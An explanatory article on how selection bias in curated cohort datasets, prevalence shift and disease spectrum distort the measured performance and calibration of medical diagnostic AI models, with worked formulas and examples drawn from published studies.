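# Selection bias in curated cohort datasets and its effect on the generalisability of medical AI

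## How medical datasets are selected and how models are scored

Diagnostic AI models learn from the scans or records of past patients with known diagnoses, then estimate whether a new patient has a disease. The past patients often come from a curated cohort, a dataset whose organisers chose patients or records by stated or unstated criteria, such as a clear diagnosis, consent, complete data or good image quality. The new patients belong to the target population, the people on whom a hospital intends to use the model. Their data, called routine data, comes from ordinary care and has not been filtered for research.

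A dataset has selection bias if it differs systematically from the target population because of how people or records entered it. "Bias" here is a statistical term and does not imply prejudice or carelessness. A team that excludes blurred scans, for example, usually has a good reason. But a model that does well on such a dataset may do worse in the clinic. A model's generalisability is how well its performance carries over to a stated target population.

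### One scan's way into a public dataset

A 61-year-old woman with weight loss and a dull pain under her ribs might be sent for a CT scan because her doctor suspects a problem with her pancreas. Two years later, that scan could be in a public dataset that anyone can download to train a cancer detector. It would first have gone through referral, consent, exclusion criteria, confirmation of the diagnosis, a quality check and labelling, and each of these steps would exclude other people's scans.

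Referral already leaves out people who never went to a doctor, those too frail to travel, and those whose doctor put the same pain down to gallstones. Asking for consent can narrow the group further. *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures* (de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues, 2023) pooled studies on the reuse of health records and found that 84% of people agreed where they had to opt in (60,800 of 72,418). But in the one study that tried both procedures, 21% opted in, while 95.6% stayed in under an opt-out rule. The people who opted in were more often men, with more education and higher incomes. Volunteer cohorts such as UK Biobank raise a similar concern.

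The study team wants patients with untreated tumours and no other major health problems, so it excludes people with earlier abdominal surgery, a second cancer or failing kidneys. Such criteria can exclude most of the patients a doctor sees. *Equiflow* (Ellen, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) cites an exercise in which researchers applied the entry criteria of 158 antidepressant trials to 1,271 outpatients with major depression. On average, a trial's criteria would have excluded 86.1% of them. The paper also cites a review of pancreatic cancer trials in which the traditional criteria about other illnesses excluded Black patients more often than white patients.

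A scan also needs a confirmed diagnosis to be included. When a surgeon removes a patient's tumour, a pathologist can confirm under the microscope that it is cancer. A patient whose doctors leave a harmless-looking cyst alone has no such proof and is left out. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) describes a parallel case in dermatology. Doctors biopsy a pigmented skin lesion only if it already looks suspicious, so a dataset with biopsy labels does not represent pigmented lesions in general.

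A technician then discards scans with noise, motion blur or missing slices, which excludes some of the patients who could not hold their breath. Finally, a radiologist outlines the tumour and attaches the label. Patients who moved away before their outcome was known have no outcome to use as a label. *Sample Selection Bias in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (Chauhan, Clifton and colleagues, 2024) centres on this kind of loss, in which the study has labels only for the people it kept.

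The woman is invented, but Ellen and colleagues followed real records through a similar sequence. In their example study, they examined whether troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, predicts death in patients with sepsis. They started with eICU, an intensive care database covering more than 200 American hospitals.

| Patients kept | Number | Mean age | Mean severity score | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
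| Everyone in intensive care | 126,750 | 62.8 | 57.3 | 77.6% |
| No known heart disease | 117,489 | 62.5 | 56.2 | 78.0% |
| With sepsis | 17,161 | 64.6 | 69.0 | 78.0% |
| With a troponin result | 1,094 | 69.1 | 76.3 | 85.3% |

Severity jumps at the sepsis step because the study is about sepsis patients, who are sicker than average, so the jump is not a flaw. The troponin step is a problem because the target population is still everyone in the sepsis row, but only about 6% of them had the test, and those patients were older, sicker and more often white. Doctors presumably ordered the test when they were worried about a patient's heart.

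These figures come from a participant flow diagram that the same group has proposed for medical AI. The flow charts that reporting checklists ask for count how many people remain after each exclusion. This one also tracks who remains, and the Equiflow software draws it automatically. For each step it computes a standardised mean difference:

SMD = (mean before − mean after) / √((variance before + variance after) / 2)

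Age at the troponin step has standard deviations of 15.5 and 13.2 years, so a shift of 4.5 years is about 0.3 standard deviations. Ellen and colleagues suggest that a shift of more than 0.1 in either direction may be meaningful.

That threshold is fairly coarse, as the paper's second example shows. Selection reduced 94,458 intensive-care stays in another database, MIMIC-IV, to 61,360, and no tracked variable moved by more than 0.07 at any step. Yet the death rate in intensive care fell from 8.0% to 6.7%, a relative drop of about 15%, which is not negligible for a model meant to predict death.

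### What the dataset shows and what practice needs

Let X stand for what the model receives as input (the scan, the record) and Y for the diagnosis, 1 for disease and 0 for none. Let S be 1 if a patient got into the dataset and 0 if not. In the notation of Castro and colleagues, the dataset shows P(X, Y | S=1), the mix of scans and diagnoses among those who got in. Practice needs P(X, Y), the mix among everybody. Bayes' rule connects the two:

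P(X, Y | S=1) = P(X, Y) × P(S=1 | X, Y) / P(S=1)

So the dataset is the target population with a weight on each kind of patient, and the weight is that kind's chance of entry divided by the average chance. If everyone had the same chance, all the weights would be 1 and one could forget about S. Castro and colleagues suspect that this rarely happens. What goes wrong otherwise depends on what S depends on, and five cases cover most of the ground:

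- Entry depends on the diagnosis alone. A team short of cancers takes 40% of those available and 4% of everyone else. In a clinic where 5% of patients have cancer, this produces a dataset in which 34% do. The sick still look like the sick in the clinic, so P(X | Y) survives. The prevalence P(Y), the share of people who have the disease, does not.
- Entry depends on severity within a diagnosis. Large, obvious tumours get in and early ones do not, or the comparison group consists of healthy organ donors and contains nobody with an inflamed pancreas, which can look like cancer. Now P(X | Y) has changed too. The label still reads "cancer" or "no cancer" but covers a narrower range of people.
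- Entry depends on personal traits such as age, sex, ethnicity or education. How much this matters depends on whether the disease looks different in the missing groups, or is more common among them for reasons that the scan does not show.
- Entry depends on the quality of the image or record.
- Entry depends jointly on the diagnosis and on some irrelevant feature. Say the cancers come mostly from a hospital whose scanner prints a mark in the corner, and the healthy scans mostly from elsewhere. The mark then predicts cancer within the dataset and nowhere else. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut.

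Selecting images for "quality" can mean judging the images themselves or the conditions in which they were taken, and the two can affect a model differently. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline, 2021) simulates a model that estimates tumour size from a CT image, where the image value is the sum of tumour size, the dose of contrast dye and noise. If the team excludes images because of how they look, the relation the model learns between image value and tumour size, P(Y | X), stays correct, because the selection depends only on the image, which the model also receives. If patients with a low dose of dye are less likely to be included, this relation changes. A given image value then tends to go with more dye and a smaller tumour than it would in the clinic, so the model will underestimate tumour size there.

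The literature usually distinguishes cases by whether selection into the dataset (S) depends on the model's input (X), the label (Y), both or neither. Chauhan and colleagues study the case where S depends only on X, which they consider the most important in practice. That assumption seems optimistic for a cohort of confirmed diagnoses, because whether a patient reaches surgery or biopsy depends on how advanced the disease is, on symptoms and on other tests, and the scan captures only part of this information.

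### Neighbouring problems

Testing a model on more patients reduces random error but not selection bias. Suppose a model catches 90% of the tumours that get into curated datasets and 75% of those in the clinic. A test on 200 curated tumours will give a figure of about 90%, with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. A test on 20,000 will cut the standard error to 0.2 points, but the figure will still be about 15 points too high for the clinic. Dockès and colleagues note more generally that more data from the same sources will not correct a systematic bias.

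Wrong labels are a separate trouble as well. A radiologist can mislabel scans in a perfectly representative dataset, and a badly skewed one can have flawless labels. (The two can pull against each other, since insisting on certain diagnoses buys clean labels at the cost of a stranger set of patients.)

Changes of scanner or era are harder to distinguish from selection. Castro and colleagues separate them by whether the difference arises in how the data are generated or in how they are collected. If a team trains a model on images from a high-resolution research scanner and the hospital has an older one, the same patient would produce a different image at each, and choosing different patients would not fix that. Under selection, each patient's data stay the same and only the patient's chance of entering the dataset varies. The distinction is less clear when a quality filter keeps only images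 that look as though they came from the better scanner, which Castro and colleagues concede is akin to a scanner change.

### Selected for training, selected for testing

Developers use data both to train a model and to test it. Selection in the training data affects what the model learns, whereas selection in the test data affects only the score that developers report, not the model itself. A model trained on a narrow cohort can still get an accurate, perhaps disappointing, score if it is tested on routine patients, and even a sound model can get an inflated score if the test patients are easy cases.

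Teams usually get their training and test data by splitting a single dataset at random. The two parts then resemble each other, so testing on one cannot reveal that neither resembles the patients seen in a clinic. Dockès and colleagues give the example of a million-dollar contest from 2017, in which entrants predicted from a CT scan whether a person would be diagnosed with lung cancer within a year. The people in the dataset were smokers without recent problems such as pneumonia. Even a winning model would not have been trained on other lung diseases that look like cancer, and the held-out scans could not have revealed this gap because they came from the same group of people.

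The usual remedy is external validation, which means testing the model on data from a source its developers did not use. This helps, but datasets collected by independent teams can share a bias. If patients with severe symptoms are hard to recruit, as Dockès and colleagues note, they will be scarce in every team's dataset.

### Scores from one small table

Suppose a model examines 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have the disease. It gives each a risk and flags those above some threshold.

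| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Cleared | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of sick people whom the model flags, 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears, 810 of 900, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are sick, 80 of 170, or 47%. Accuracy is the share of all 1,000 people whom the model classifies correctly, 89%, but a rule that cleared everyone would score higher, at 90%. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, a guide for clinicians and researchers, warns that accuracy can mislead in this way when a condition is rare. Balanced accuracy avoids the problem by averaging sensitivity and specificity, which gives 85% for the model and 50% for the rule that clears everyone.

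The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the model gives a random person with the disease a higher score than a random person without it. The table contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs. If the model could only output "flagged" or "cleared", it would rank 80 × 810 = 64,800 pairs correctly, rank 20 × 90 = 1,800 backwards and tie on the other 23,400. Counting each tie as half a correct pair gives 76,500 out of 90,000, or an AUC of 0.85, the same as the balanced accuracy. Real models give graded risks, which break most of the ties, and their AUC covers every threshold.

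Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. If the model gave each flagged patient a risk of 47% and each cleared patient a risk of 2.4%, it would be well calibrated, because those are the observed frequencies in the two rows. If it gave them 90% and 20% instead, it would predict 319 cases where there are 100, but its AUC would not change, because the patients would still be in the same order. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91 in 894 women. Its AUC would still be 0.91 if all its predicted risks were divided by 100, even though nobody would then get cancer surgery.

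Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting the AUC, a calibration plot, the spread of predicted risks among people with and without the disease, and a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, which weighs missed disease against false alarms. For ADNEX, doctors often use a threshold of 10%, which amounts to accepting up to nine needless advanced operations for each woman with cancer who gets one. Balanced accuracy doesn't account for such a judgement. It is a rescaled version of the Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus one), and Van Calster and colleagues object that maximising this index treats sensitivity and specificity as equally important, which is almost never right in medicine.

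Sensitivity is calculated only from people with the disease and specificity only from people without it, while the AUC compares the two groups regardless of their size. A dataset with extra cancers that is otherwise typical therefore has the same expected value for all three. Positive predictive value and calibration depend on the mix of the two groups, so they change with prevalence. Selection by severity changes which people are in each group, so it can change any of these scores.

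### How common it is

The most direct count for public imaging data comes from *State of abdominal CT datasets* (Danaei, Dehghanian and colleagues, 2026), which catalogued 45 public datasets and rated the risk of bias in the 22 with at least 100 public cases. Its ratings table lists 15 of the 22 (68%) at high risk of selection bias, a count repeated in the abstract, and 12 (55%) at high risk of spectrum bias. The text instead gives 57% and 52%, neither of which is possible with 22 datasets. These percentages match 11 and 10 of the 19 datasets rated in the preprint of the same title (Danaei, Dehghanian and colleagues, 2025) and seem to have been left unchanged when datasets were added, so the table's figures are the ones to use. The discussion also states that no dataset earned a low-risk rating for selection, although the table rates three as low risk.

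The 2026 review uses "selection bias" to mean a comparison group that lacks the conditions a doctor would have to tell apart from the disease. It uses "spectrum bias" to mean a narrow range of severity and variety among patients with the disease. Both fall under the severity case above, so 68% is not the share of datasets with selection bias in the broad sense. Uneven coverage of ethnic groups is a separate category, in which 16 of 22 datasets were at high risk.

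The ratings reflect which patients the datasets include, such as candidates for pancreatic cancer surgery, patients with stage II bowel cancer before an operation, and people with tumours in only one kidney. Many of these datasets are meant to train software to outline organs and tumours, and leaving out conditions that resemble the target disease may do little harm for that purpose. The omission becomes a problem when someone uses the datasets to build or test a detector. The three raters based their judgements on published documentation and did not measure how much the datasets differ from patients seen in a clinic, though they agreed well on selection (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement).

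Of the 47,049 CT studies across the catalogue's 45 datasets, only 23,746 were original; the rest were repeats from earlier collections. A team that trains a model on one dataset and uses another for external validation may therefore be testing on some of the same patients, chosen by the same surgeons.

Estimates outside imaging are lower, or at least less clear. Chauhan and colleagues cite a review of 152 studies of machine-learning prediction models, in which 63 studies had unrepresentative participants or did not give enough information to tell. They also cite a larger survey of reviews, which covered 2,104 models. Only 1,039 of these had been rated for risk of bias in participant selection, and 25% of those were rated high risk.

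## Class balance: the share of sick patients in the data

The simplest selection depends only on the diagnosis. If a team includes a larger share of sick patients than of everyone else, but picks at random within each group, the dataset is enriched. Its prevalence P(Y) is higher than in the clinic, but P(X | Y) is the same. The review *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) calls this label shift, while many imaging researchers call it prevalence shift.

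### Why researchers enrich

The precision of a measured sensitivity depends on the number of sick people in the test set, not the number of healthy people. Measuring a sensitivity of about 90% with a standard error of 2 percentage points requires 225 sick people, since 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.02² = 225. To find that many, a team would have to enrol about 11,250 consecutive patients in a clinic where 2% have the disease, or 225,000 where 0.1% have it. A team that recruits sick and healthy people separately needs only 450 people, 225 in each group.

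Barrett's oesophagus is a typical case. Chronic acid reflux alters the lining of the lower oesophagus, and patients return for regular endoscopies because the altered lining can turn cancerous. Far fewer than 1% of these patients develop cancer in any one year. In *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*, Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues (2026) point out that normal images are therefore plentiful and images of neoplasia (early cancer or its precursors) are scarce. A public dataset from 2015, however, had 100 images of each.

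### What a positive result is worth

Suppose a model has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.90. Among 10,000 people, its flags would work out as follows:

| Prevalence | Sick people flagged | Healthy people flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 90% |
| 10% | 900 | 900 | 50% |
| 2% | 180 | 980 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 999 | 0.9% |

The general formula is:

PPV = sensitivity × prevalence / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

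The model makes errors at the same rates in every row. A developer who tests it on a dataset where half the patients are sick can correctly report a predictive value of 90%, but in the clinic where 2% are sick, five out of six flags will be false.

Jaspers and colleagues showed that a model's positive predictive value falls when disease is rarer, using models from RARE25, a contest to detect neoplasia in Barrett's oesophagus. Eleven teams submitted models for a hidden test set of 26,408 images, of which 12% showed neoplasia. The organisers set each model's threshold so that it caught 90% of the neoplasia, then computed its positive predictive value. The winning model, which had an AUC of 0.920, scored 32%. The organisers also drew 1,000 random versions of the test set with one neoplasia image per 100 normal ones, the ratio they expect in routine surveillance. The winner's median positive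 predictive value on these sets was 3.5%, or about 28 false alarms for each correct one.

Almost all of this fall is arithmetic. A predictive value of 32% at the first prevalence implies that the model flagged about 27% of normal images, and the same 27% at the second prevalence gives a predictive value of 3.3%. (The paper describes the test set as reflecting routine prevalence, which is true only of the resampled versions.)

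When a disease is rare, even a tiny false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than true cases. In *Evaluating algorithmic approaches to rare disease case-finding*, Boardman-Pretty, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 42 algorithms that search British general practice records for signs of 34 rare diseases. Their data covered 39,655 patients with one of these diseases and two million random controls. The median specificity was 99.9966%, or about one false alarm per 29,000 people without the disease. Yet the median positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the disease, was only 3.1% after adjustment to each disease's published prevalence, partly because the algorithms also missed most cases. The adjusted value depends heavily on which prevalence is used. For Williams syndrome, a genetic disorder, it was 42% with the published prevalence and 10.7% with the prevalence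 coded in the records.

### Correcting a predicted risk

The same reasoning applies to the risk that a model gives a single patient. Bayes' rule, written in odds, separates what the scan contributes from what the prevalence contributes:

P(Y=1 | X) / P(Y=0 | X) = [P(X | Y=1) / P(X | Y=0)] × [P(Y=1) / P(Y=0)]

The first bracket is the likelihood ratio: how much more common such a scan is among the sick than among everyone else. If entry depends on the diagnosis alone, this ratio is the same in the dataset and in the target population. Only the second bracket, the prevalence odds, differs. Taking logarithms, with logit(p) = ln[p / (1 − p)], gives one equation for each setting:

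logit(p_dataset) = ln(likelihood ratio) + logit(prevalence_dataset)

logit(p_target) = ln(likelihood ratio) + logit(prevalence_target)

Subtracting the first from the second removes the likelihood ratio, which nobody knows, and leaves a usable correction:

logit(p_target) = logit(p_dataset) − logit(prevalence_dataset) + logit(prevalence_target)

Suppose a model trained on a dataset in which half the patients are sick gives a score of 0.80 to a patient at a clinic where the prevalence is 2%. The logits of the score, the training prevalence and the clinic prevalence are 1.39, 0 and −3.89. They add up to −2.51, which is a risk of about 0.08. The calculation is quicker in odds. A score of 0.80 means odds of 4 to 1, and the prevalence odds fall from 1 to 1 in the dataset to 1 to 49 at the clinic, so the corrected odds are 4 to 49.

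A team that knows its own sampling rates can correct the model's scores without knowing the prevalences. If it included 40% of the available cancer patients and 4% of everyone else, cancer patients were ten times as likely to be included. Dividing the predicted odds by ten undoes this enrichment and lowers a score of 0.80 to 0.29.

Thresholds need the same conversion. A doctor in the 2% clinic who wants to act on risks above 10% should set the half-and-half model's threshold at an uncorrected score of 0.84. At the default of 0.50, the model would flag everyone whose real risk exceeded 2%.

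### When the correction fails

Enrichment does not change sensitivity, specificity or AUC, and the correction works, when sick patients look the same in both settings and healthy patients do too. Random sampling within each group guarantees this. But curated cohorts often take their cancer cases from surgical patients, who have a particular kind of tumour, and their healthy scans from volunteers or another hospital. Selection then depends on more than the diagnosis, and adding a constant to every logit cannot correct for the missing patients. Sensitivity and specificity do vary between settings.

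Prevalence can also differ for reasons unrelated to sampling. One hospital may see more cancer than another because its patients are older, and tumours may be easier or harder to see in older patients. The difference in prevalence would then explain only part of the difference between the hospitals.

A change in prevalence alone cannot lower AUC, so a fall in AUC suggests another problem. During RARE25, a team from the University of Tokyo measured an average AUC of 0.946 by cross-validation on the training images, which came from two Dutch centres, but 0.771 on a separate development set. Differences between hospitals are a likely cause, and Jaspers and colleagues also warn that cross-validation is unreliable with so few positive images (158 in the whole training set).

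### Balancing the classes by resampling

Many developers change the class balance after collecting the data. Random undersampling discards patient records from the larger group until the two groups are the same size. Random oversampling duplicates records from the smaller group. SMOTE (synthetic minority oversampling technique) creates new records for the smaller group by interpolating between similar real ones.

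Researchers often balance their data because a model seems to miss sick patients. If 1% of patients have a disease, hardly anyone's risk reaches 50%, so a model with a 50% threshold flags almost nobody. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) argued in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* that the threshold is at fault. They simulated 24 situations with different sample sizes, numbers of predictors and shares of patients with the outcome, and ran each 2,000 times. In each run they fitted logistic regression models to the original data and to data balanced by the three methods, then tested the models on 100,000 simulated patients with the original class balance.

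Balancing never raised the median AUC, but it made the predicted risks far too high. The team measured this with the calibration intercept, the constant that must be added to every predicted logit to make the risks right on average. A well-calibrated model has an intercept of 0. After balancing, the median intercepts were −4.5 or lower where 1% of patients had the outcome, −2.1 or lower at 10% and −0.7 or lower at 30%. The prevalence correction predicts about −4.6, −2.2 and −0.8, because balancing raises the share of sick patients in the training data, as enrichment does.

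Real patient data show much the same. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained published risk models on ten clinical datasets totalling 605,842 patients, changing only the class balance of the training data. The table compares some of their calibration intercepts, and one from a study of ovarian tumours by van den Goorbergh and colleagues, with the values predicted by the prevalence correction.

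| Outcome | Share with the outcome | Intercept, original data | Intercept, after undersampling | Predicted by the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant ovarian tumour | 19.2% | 0.06 | −1.50 | −1.44 |
| Self-reported diabetes | 13.9% | −0.09 | −1.83 | −1.82 |
| Coronary artery disease | 11.1% | 0.05 | −2.12 | −2.08 |
| Death within 48 hours in intensive care | 4.6% | −0.05 | −3.16 | −3.03 |
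| Undiagnosed type 2 diabetes | 4.0% | −0.20 | −3.42 | −3.18 |
| Low blood sugar in the coming week | 9.6% | −0.12 | −1.02 | −2.24 |

The figures in the last row don't fit together, most likely because the stated 9.6% share of sick patients is wrong. The Brier score is the average squared difference between predicted risk and outcome, so lower is better. If the share were right, giving every patient a risk of 9.6% would produce a Brier score of 0.087, but the trained model scored 0.138. A share near 29% in the test data would explain both the Brier score and the intercept.

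Across their datasets, Andersen and colleagues found median changes in AUC of −0.002 for oversampling, −0.004 for undersampling and −0.01 for SMOTE. The only improvement they single out came from undersampling in a very large intensive care dataset, where the AUC for predicting low blood sugar rose from 0.88 to 0.91 but the Brier score worsened from 0.016 to 0.118.

Balancing the training data makes a model flag more sick patients at a threshold of 0.50, but lowering the threshold does the same without retraining. In the ovarian tumour study, the model trained on the original data had a sensitivity of 31% and a specificity of 96% at 0.50. Balancing the training data brought sensitivity to around 70% and specificity to around 75%, and so did lowering the original model's threshold to 0.192, the share of malignant tumours in the training data. But the balanced models' predicted risks were misleading.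 A doctor who used them to refer every woman with a risk above 30% would have achieved a lower net benefit than one who referred nobody.

A developer can often correct the miscalibration afterwards. For logistic regression, van den Goorbergh and colleagues re-estimated the intercept on the original training data, which brought nearly all the median calibration intercepts to within 0.07 of zero. Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues, in *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*, derived a correction for models trained on artificially balanced data. The correction preserved the AUC and generally improved calibration.

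More flexible models are harder to recalibrate. Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024), in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, tested six algorithms in simulations, including random forests and support vector machines, and found that recalibration did not always fix the overestimated risks. One of the models that Andersen and colleagues retrained may show why. It predicted undiagnosed diabetes and was built with AutoGluon, a program that combines many kinds of model. After SMOTE, its AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.73 and its calibration slope from 0.98 to 0.17. The ideal slope is 1, and one this low means that the predicted risks were far too extreme. Perhaps the program overfitted to the synthetic patients. Shifting every logit by the same amount could not have fixed this, because it changes neither the AUC nor the slope.

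A model can also learn more from enrichment at the point of collection than from resampling. A team that seeks out more cancers gains information about cancer, whereas oversampling adds none and undersampling discards some. With 2,500 patients and an outcome in 1% of them, undersampling leaves about 25 patients in each group. Ordinary logistic regression with 24 predictors often failed to converge on so few patients. Milder ratios might still help, since Andersen and colleagues tested only equal groups, but a developer would have to show a gain in AUC to justify using them.

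Oversampling before splitting the data can also put copies of a patient, or synthetic patients derived from one, in both the training and the test set. *Applying oversampling before cross-validation will lead to high bias in radiomics* reports a simulation on purely random data, on which no model can beat an AUC of about 0.5. Applying the oversampling method SMOTE within cross-validation gave an AUC of about 0.5, while applying it beforehand made models seem to perform far better than chance.

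### Image classifiers and unknown prevalence

Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, measured the effect of a changed class balance in 30 public image tasks, from X-rays to retinal photographs. They trained a neural network for each task and tested it on a balanced set, then on sets in which the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. Calibration error generally grew with the mismatch in class balance. Temperature scaling, a popular remedy that divides all of a network's raw scores by one number, was not enough, because it changes the spread of the scores but cannot shift one class relative to another. Adding a constant to each class's score, fitted with weights for the expected prevalences, kept the error close to zero. With two classes, these constants serve the same purpose as the logit correction.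 This recalibration reduced the loss from wrong decisions by 25% on average, with every error counted equally.

The AUC and balanced accuracy measured on the balanced sets carried over to the others, while accuracy was off by up to 0.18 even before any recalibration. But Godau and colleagues made the new sets by drawing different numbers of images per class from the same sources, so P(X | Y) could not change. Their experiment shows that the correction works when P(X | Y) stays the same, but not how often that happens. Developers seldom try the correction. Of 53 papers that used the same datasets, only one explicitly mentioned recalibration.

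A hospital that wants to apply the correction may not know its own prevalence. It can estimate it from patients without confirmed diagnoses, because the share that a model flags depends on the prevalence:

share flagged = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90 and the model flags 11.6% of patients, the prevalence is (0.116 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 2%. The journal version of the image study, *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), reports that prevalence estimates from data were accurate across the 30 tasks. However, small errors in the assumed specificity can change the estimate considerably. If the model's specificity in the hospital were 0.88, it would flag 13.6% of patients, and the same calculation, still assuming 0.90, would give a prevalence of more than 4%, over twice the true figure.

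Results from independent datasets are less encouraging. In *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (2026), a study of retinal photographs, corrections estimated from unlabelled images helped some single models on one outside collection, in one case by 0.085, but generally made combinations of models less accurate. *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping* (2026) describes a more basic failure, in which the estimation methods do not detect that one cohort's labelling rules omit a tumour subtype included in the other's. A researcher has to find the omission in the cohort's documentation.

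### The VAIB mammography study

*Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* (Schurz, Solander and colleagues, 2025) examines two separate errors in Swedish breast screening data, a share of cancers that differs from the target population's and a sample of women who don't represent that population. The mammograms come from VAIB, a platform for validating AI in breast imaging that covers three regions. The team linked screening examinations to the national breast cancer register and counted an examination as a cancer case if the woman was diagnosed within 36 months.

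The team built two datasets from these. The case-control dataset covers 2008 to 2019 and has 7,790 examinations from 6,028 women with cancer and 38,509 examinations from 27,422 women without. For each woman with cancer, the team drew five healthy women at random from the same screening year. The cohort dataset has every screening examination from 2017, 867 with cancer and 40,022 without, a prevalence of 2.1%.

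Three commercial AI systems, from Lunit, Vara and Therapixel, scored the examinations. A screening programme must choose a threshold score above which it treats an examination as suspicious. The team chose the threshold at which the AI would detect cancers at the same rate as two radiologists. They call this step calibration, which here means setting a threshold, not matching predicted risks to observed frequencies. They set the threshold on deliberately skewed data, then applied it to representative data. The table gives the resulting relative changes and their range across the three systems. GE and Philips make mammography machines.

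| Data used to set the threshold | Change in cancers detected | Change in false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers from early years, healthy women from late years | −2.7% to +1.1% | −13.3% to +5.9% |
| Cancers from late years, healthy women from early years | +17.3% to +19.2% | +86.9% to +130% |
| Cancers in women over 55, healthy women of 55 or under | −0.2% to +3.8% | −0.2% to +18.8% |
| Cancers in women of 55 or under, healthy women over 55 | +15.5% to +26.8% | +95% to +159.5% |
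| Only women with dense breasts | +8.3% to +15.8% | +44.3% to +80.4% |
| Everyone except those with the densest breasts | +6.2% to +6.8% | +26.9% to +35.1% |
| Only invasive cancers | +7.9% to +9.3% | +38.2% to +41.8% |
| Philips images, for use on GE images | −32.5% to −13.1% | −78.2% to −39.2% |
| GE images, for use on Philips images | +10.6% to +33.4% | +62.9% to +442% |

Skewed calibration data move the threshold along a single scale of scores, so detection and false alarms rise or fall together. If the cancers in the calibration data are hard for the AI to detect, as they are in younger women, the threshold has to drop to catch enough of them, which makes it too low for everyone else. The make of imaging machine had the largest effect. All three systems performed better on Philips images than on GE images. With a threshold set on GE images, one system raised more than five times as many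 false alarms on Philips images.

Such errors may not show up in the AUC. Leaving out the small group of women with the densest breasts did not significantly change any system's AUC, but it moved the threshold enough to raise the false-positive rate by about 30%. A prevalence correction could not have helped in any of these cases, because the problem was which women made up the groups with and without cancer, or which machine took their images.

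The length of follow-up changed the comparison between AI and radiologists. Radiologists' sensitivity was 93% when the team counted only cancers diagnosed within 12 months, 73% at 24 months, 54% at 36 months and 33% at 48 months. Short follow-up favours radiologists, presumably because their own suspicions led to many of the early diagnoses. Schurz and colleagues chose 36 months because the AI systems and the radiologists performed equally well at that point, which is a slightly circular way to choose the follow-up period for comparing them.

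The study suggests that reweighting can correct for the share of cancers in a case-control dataset. The team took the 2017 part of the dataset, with 867 cancer examinations and 4,334 healthy ones, and reweighted it to the cohort's prevalence, either by duplicating healthy examinations (about nine copies of each) or by drawing weighted random samples. Both methods gave results statistically similar to those from the full cohort, with about an eighth of the examinations. Cutting the healthy group to one per cancer gave similar estimates with wider confidence intervals. Duplication gave narrower intervals than weighted sampling, but some of that precision is probably spurious, because nine copies of a mammogram hold no more information than the original.

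This was a fairly easy test, however. The team compared the accuracy of the radiologists' double reading in the two datasets, not the scores of the AI systems. The case-control dataset included every woman with a diagnosis, so its 867 cancer examinations should be the same as those in the cohort, and the sensitivity could hardly differ. That left the specificity to test, and 4,334 randomly chosen women are enough to measure it to within about half a percentage point. The result supports enrichment when a team draws both groups from one screening programme and picks the healthy women at random. It does not extend to a dataset that combines cancers from a surgical clinic with scans of healthy volunteers.

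## Disease spectrum: which sick and which healthy people are included

Two datasets with the same prevalence can differ in disease spectrum, which is the mix of severities and subtypes among the sick, and of healthy people and look-alike conditions among the rest. This can make one dataset far easier for a model than the other. For example, one might combine large, obvious tumours with scans of healthy volunteers, while another combines early tumours with scans of patients whose inflamed pancreas looks like cancer. If both have a prevalence of 50%, then in the earlier notation P(Y) is the same in both but P(X | Y) is not.

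In *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests* (1978), Ransohoff and Feinstein asked why many diagnostic tests had turned out to be worthless after an optimistic start. They found two major problems in the investigations they reviewed. The range of patients, with or without the disease, was too narrow, which can make both sensitivity and specificity look too high. Also, the people who interpreted the test did not always work independently of those who settled the diagnosis.

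The term "spectrum bias" grew out of that paper but does not appear in it, as Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*. They prefer "spectrum effect" because a test normally performs differently in different groups of patients. The variation becomes a bias when someone applies a performance figure from one group to another.

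### The same model with two mixes of patients

Suppose a model finds 98% of severe cases and 70% of mild ones. Its overall sensitivity depends on how common each kind of case is:

sensitivity = share severe × 0.98 + share mild × 0.70

The same model would find 92% of tumours where four in five cases are severe, but only 76% where one in five is severe, even though its chance of finding any given tumour is the same in both places.

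Specificity likewise depends on which people without the disease are included. Suppose the model correctly classifies as negative 98% of healthy volunteers but only 80% of patients with look-alike conditions. Its specificity is 98% in a dataset where the comparison group is all volunteers. In a clinic where two in three people without the disease have a look-alike condition, its specificity is 86%, so the false-positive rate is 14% instead of 2%.

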